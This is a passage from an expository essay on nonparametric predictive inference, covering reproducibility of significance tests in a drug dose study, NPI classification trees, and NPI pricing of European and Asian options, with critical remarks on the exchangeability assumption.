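A laboratory may want to know whether repeating a significance test would give the same yes-or-no result. Simkus, Coolen-Maturi and colleagues (2025) treat this as a forecasting problem in *Statistical Perspectives on Reproducibility*. They consider the possible orderings of the old sample and an imagined new sample of the same size, and count those in which the new test must agree with the old one and those in which it can.

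Suppose a valve type passes inspection if at least three of four tested valves open, and exactly three did. A second test of four new valves is certain to pass if the third-least stiff new valve is less stiff than the third-least stiff old one. By symmetry, this has probability 1/2, which is the lower probability of a second pass. The second test can pass in 55 of the 70 possible orderings of the eight valves by stiffness, so the upper probability is 0.79. If all four old valves had opened, the lower and upper probabilities would be 0.79 and 1, so a pass is less likely to be repeated when the first test only just met the standard.

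Exact bounds are hard to calculate for the t-test, the usual test for a difference between two averages, because the smallest and largest possible test results for each ordering depend on both the average and the spread. Simkus, Coolen and colleagues therefore use the NPI bootstrap in *Statistical reproducibility for pairwise t-tests in pharmaceutical research* (2021). It draws new values one at a time from randomly chosen gaps, treating all points within a gap as equally likely, so it gives a single number instead of two bounds.

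Nonparametric predictive inference has been applied to a drug experiment from AstraZeneca. The experiment had six groups, A to F, with eight to ten measurements each. Group A was the untreated control, and the dose increased from B to F. Five t-tests were used to check whether each dose worked better than the one before it, and "no difference" was rejected if the p-value was below 0.05.

| Comparison | p-value | Better at the higher dose? | Reproducibility, t-test | Reproducibility, Wilcoxon's test |
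|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.0003 | yes | 0.937 | 0.902 |
| B and C | under 0.0001 | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| C and D | 0.0007 | yes | 0.880 | 0.862 |
| D and E | 0.019 | yes | 0.586 | 0.606 |
| E and F | 0.598 | no | 0.911 | 0.935 |

The estimated chance that a repeat would again find E better than D is only 0.586, although many readers would think a p-value of 0.019 fairly safe. The two kinds of test gave similar figures, perhaps because the log-transformed data were close to normal.

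The company chose dose E because the tests found an improvement at every step up to E but none from E to F. A repeat leads to the same choice only if all five results recur, which happened in 400 of 1,000 simulated repeats. In another 319, the test of D against E also found no improvement, which would have led to dose D.

An alternative is to assume that the observed difference between two groups is the true difference and calculate how often a new test would detect it. For D and E, this gives about 0.70, which is higher than 0.586 partly because the calculation doesn't allow for the possibility that the first experiment overstated the difference.

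Nobody repeated the experiment, so neither figure has been tested. Simkus and colleagues also simulated many pairs of samples from normal distributions, but they examined how the estimates vary with the p-value and did not check whether repeats agree as often as the estimates imply.

In *Parametric Predictive Bootstrap Method for the Reproducibility of Hypothesis Tests*, Aldawsari, Coolen-Maturi and Coolen (2025) compared the NPI bootstrap with a method that assumes a family of distributions. The parametric method gave less variable estimates in simulations, which they attribute to the assumed model. The result does not favor NPI, which two of the three also develop. But less variable estimates are better only if the assumed family is roughly right, because otherwise they can be consistently wrong.

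All these figures assume that the repeat is exchangeable with the original. Simkus and colleagues accept in their 2025 review that nobody can verify this assumption. They think the assumption is reasonable if the same team repeats the experiment in the same laboratory with the same method, debatable if the laboratory changes, and wrong if the method changes.

Real replications often do much worse than such figures suggest. The review describes how scientists at the company Amgen tried to confirm 53 published cancer studies and failed for 47 of them. In psychology, 97% of a set of original studies had p-values below 0.05, but only 36% of the replications did. One reason is that journals prefer striking results. An experiment published because its result was striking is no longer exchangeable with a repeat, even in the same laboratory, and no calculation from its data alone can correct for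 this.

### Classification trees

A classification tree sorts cases into classes by asking a series of questions, such as whether a patient has a fever. Whoever builds the tree must decide at each point which question to ask next and when to stop. *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* makes both decisions with the NPI bounds for yes-or-no data and for categories. The method calculates lower and upper probabilities that the answer to a question will point to the correct class. It adds the question to the tree only if both are higher than the bounds for guessing the most common class. Otherwise it stops, even if the comparison is inconclusive. If 70 of 100 cases belong to one class, for example, the bounds for guessing that class are 70/101 and 71/101.

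The 2021 study compared this method with five others on 13 public data sets. It used tenfold cross-validation, which repeatedly builds a tree on nine tenths of the records and tests it on the rest. The new method classified 84.19% of cases correctly on average, compared with 83.79% for the best tree based on Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model and 82.99% for C4.5, a widely used program from the 1990s.

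Most of the lead over C4.5 comes from one data set of 24 records about contact lenses, on which the new method scored 81.67% and C4.5 scored 70.00%. Without that data set, the average lead falls from 1.2 percentage points to 0.3. Coolen and two colleagues invented the method and ran the comparison themselves. They compared it only with single trees, not with methods that combine many trees, which were already standard by then and usually predict better. The results therefore do not show how NPI would compare with a modern classifier.

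Cross-validation splits the records at random, so exchangeability was not in doubt here. This also means the results do not show how the trees would perform on next year's patients if the mix of cases changed.

### Shares and options

Finance has plenty of data for NPI, but the assumption of exchangeability is least secure there. In 2017, Baker, Coolen-Maturi and Coolen used NPI to forecast share returns and compare them in pairs. Ting He worked with Coolen and Coolen-Maturi on pricing European and American options before writing the study of Asian options.

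A European call option gives its holder the right to buy something at a fixed price, called the strike price, only on a set date. Suppose a share costs 100 euros and rises or falls by 10 euros each day. An option to buy it for 100 euros after two days pays 20 euros if the share rises twice and nothing otherwise. If the share rose on three of the past four days, the counts are the same as for the valves, so the probability of two rises is between 6/15 and 10/15. The expected payoff is then between 8 and 13.33 euros. An investor who uses these bounds as prices would buy the option for up to 8 euros and sell it for 13.33 or more.

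The standard theory gives a price of 5 euros, whatever the probability of a rise. A dealer can borrow 45 euros, add 5 of her own and buy half a share. If the share rises, she borrows another 55 euros to buy the other half. If it falls, she sells her half share and repays the loan. In every case this produces exactly the option's payoff, so she can sell the option to the NPI investor for 8 euros and keep 3 for certain. The NPI bounds may be a good forecast of the payoff, but they are a poor guide to the price when people can trade the share. The same problem affects any option price taken straight from past returns.

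An Asian option pays according to the average price over a period. To forecast this average, *Nonparametric Predictive Inference for Asian options* sorts the past daily returns, counts the possible orderings of past and future returns, and puts each future return at the left or right end of the gap between past returns where it falls. The user must choose the lowest and highest possible returns. The study tested the method on simulated prices by computing a price interval from each 100-day history and checking whether it contained the payoff calculated from the next ten days.

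| Daily volatility | Intervals about 3 to 4 wide | Intervals about 1 to 1.5 wide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 96.5% |
| 2% | 98.3% | 96.0% |
| 3% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| 5% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| 10% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

The starting price was 50, so even the narrower intervals are fairly wide. The prices were simulated with geometric Brownian motion, the standard model of share prices. The table shows how the method's success falls as volatility rises, but not whether it beats the usual approach, because no other method was tested on the same payoffs. Daily returns in this model are independent draws from one distribution, which makes them exchangeable, so in this respect the conditions were ideal for the method.

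The study also priced one actual option on American crude oil, with a strike price of $54 and a market price of $2.83 on 23 October 2019.

| Past prices used | NPI price interval, dollars | Contains 2.83? |
|---|---|---|
| ten years | 2.62 to 3.29 | yes |
| one year | 2.45 to 2.54 | no |
| mainly the last six months | 2.76 to 2.94 | yes |

The one-year interval is the narrowest and does not contain the market price. Oil prices had fallen steeply in late 2018, and the study then gave more weight to the calmer months that followed. That may be sensible, but the study made the change after its first result had missed the market price, and matching one known price after an adjustment is weak evidence that the method works.

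### Returns that arrive in clusters

In real markets, large price changes tend to follow other large ones, whether up or down. The order of the returns therefore carries information, which violates the assumption of exchangeability.

Suppose a share moved by more than 2% on 30 of the past 250 days, 15 times up and 15 times down, and 25 of those 30 moves came in the last 50 days. NPI puts the probability of such a move on the next day between 30/251 and 32/251 (0.120 and 0.127). Based on only the last 50 days, the bounds are 25/51 and 27/51 (0.49 and 0.53). The first range is very narrow but almost certainly wrong. If the 250 returns were exchangeable, the chance of at least 25 of the 30 large moves falling in the last 50 days would be less than one in a billion.

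This check works because large moves are numerous and easy to count. The workshop could make the same check on its seals, but with five lifetimes it would notice only a very obvious trend.

The error grows when the forecast covers several days. NPI allows for large moves being more common than the record suggests, so it gives a run of them a somewhat higher probability. But it does not adjust for current market conditions, so it understates the coming week's risk when the market is turbulent and overstates it after a long calm.

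Using only recent data reduces the problem but leaves fewer observations, and the user has to decide when the calm period ended. Ting He acknowledges that exchangeability becomes less reasonable the further ahead one forecasts, and recommends the method for products with low volatility. Users can also divide each return by an estimate of volatility at the time and apply A(n) to the results. These scaled returns are closer to exchangeable, but the forecast depends on a model of how volatility changes.
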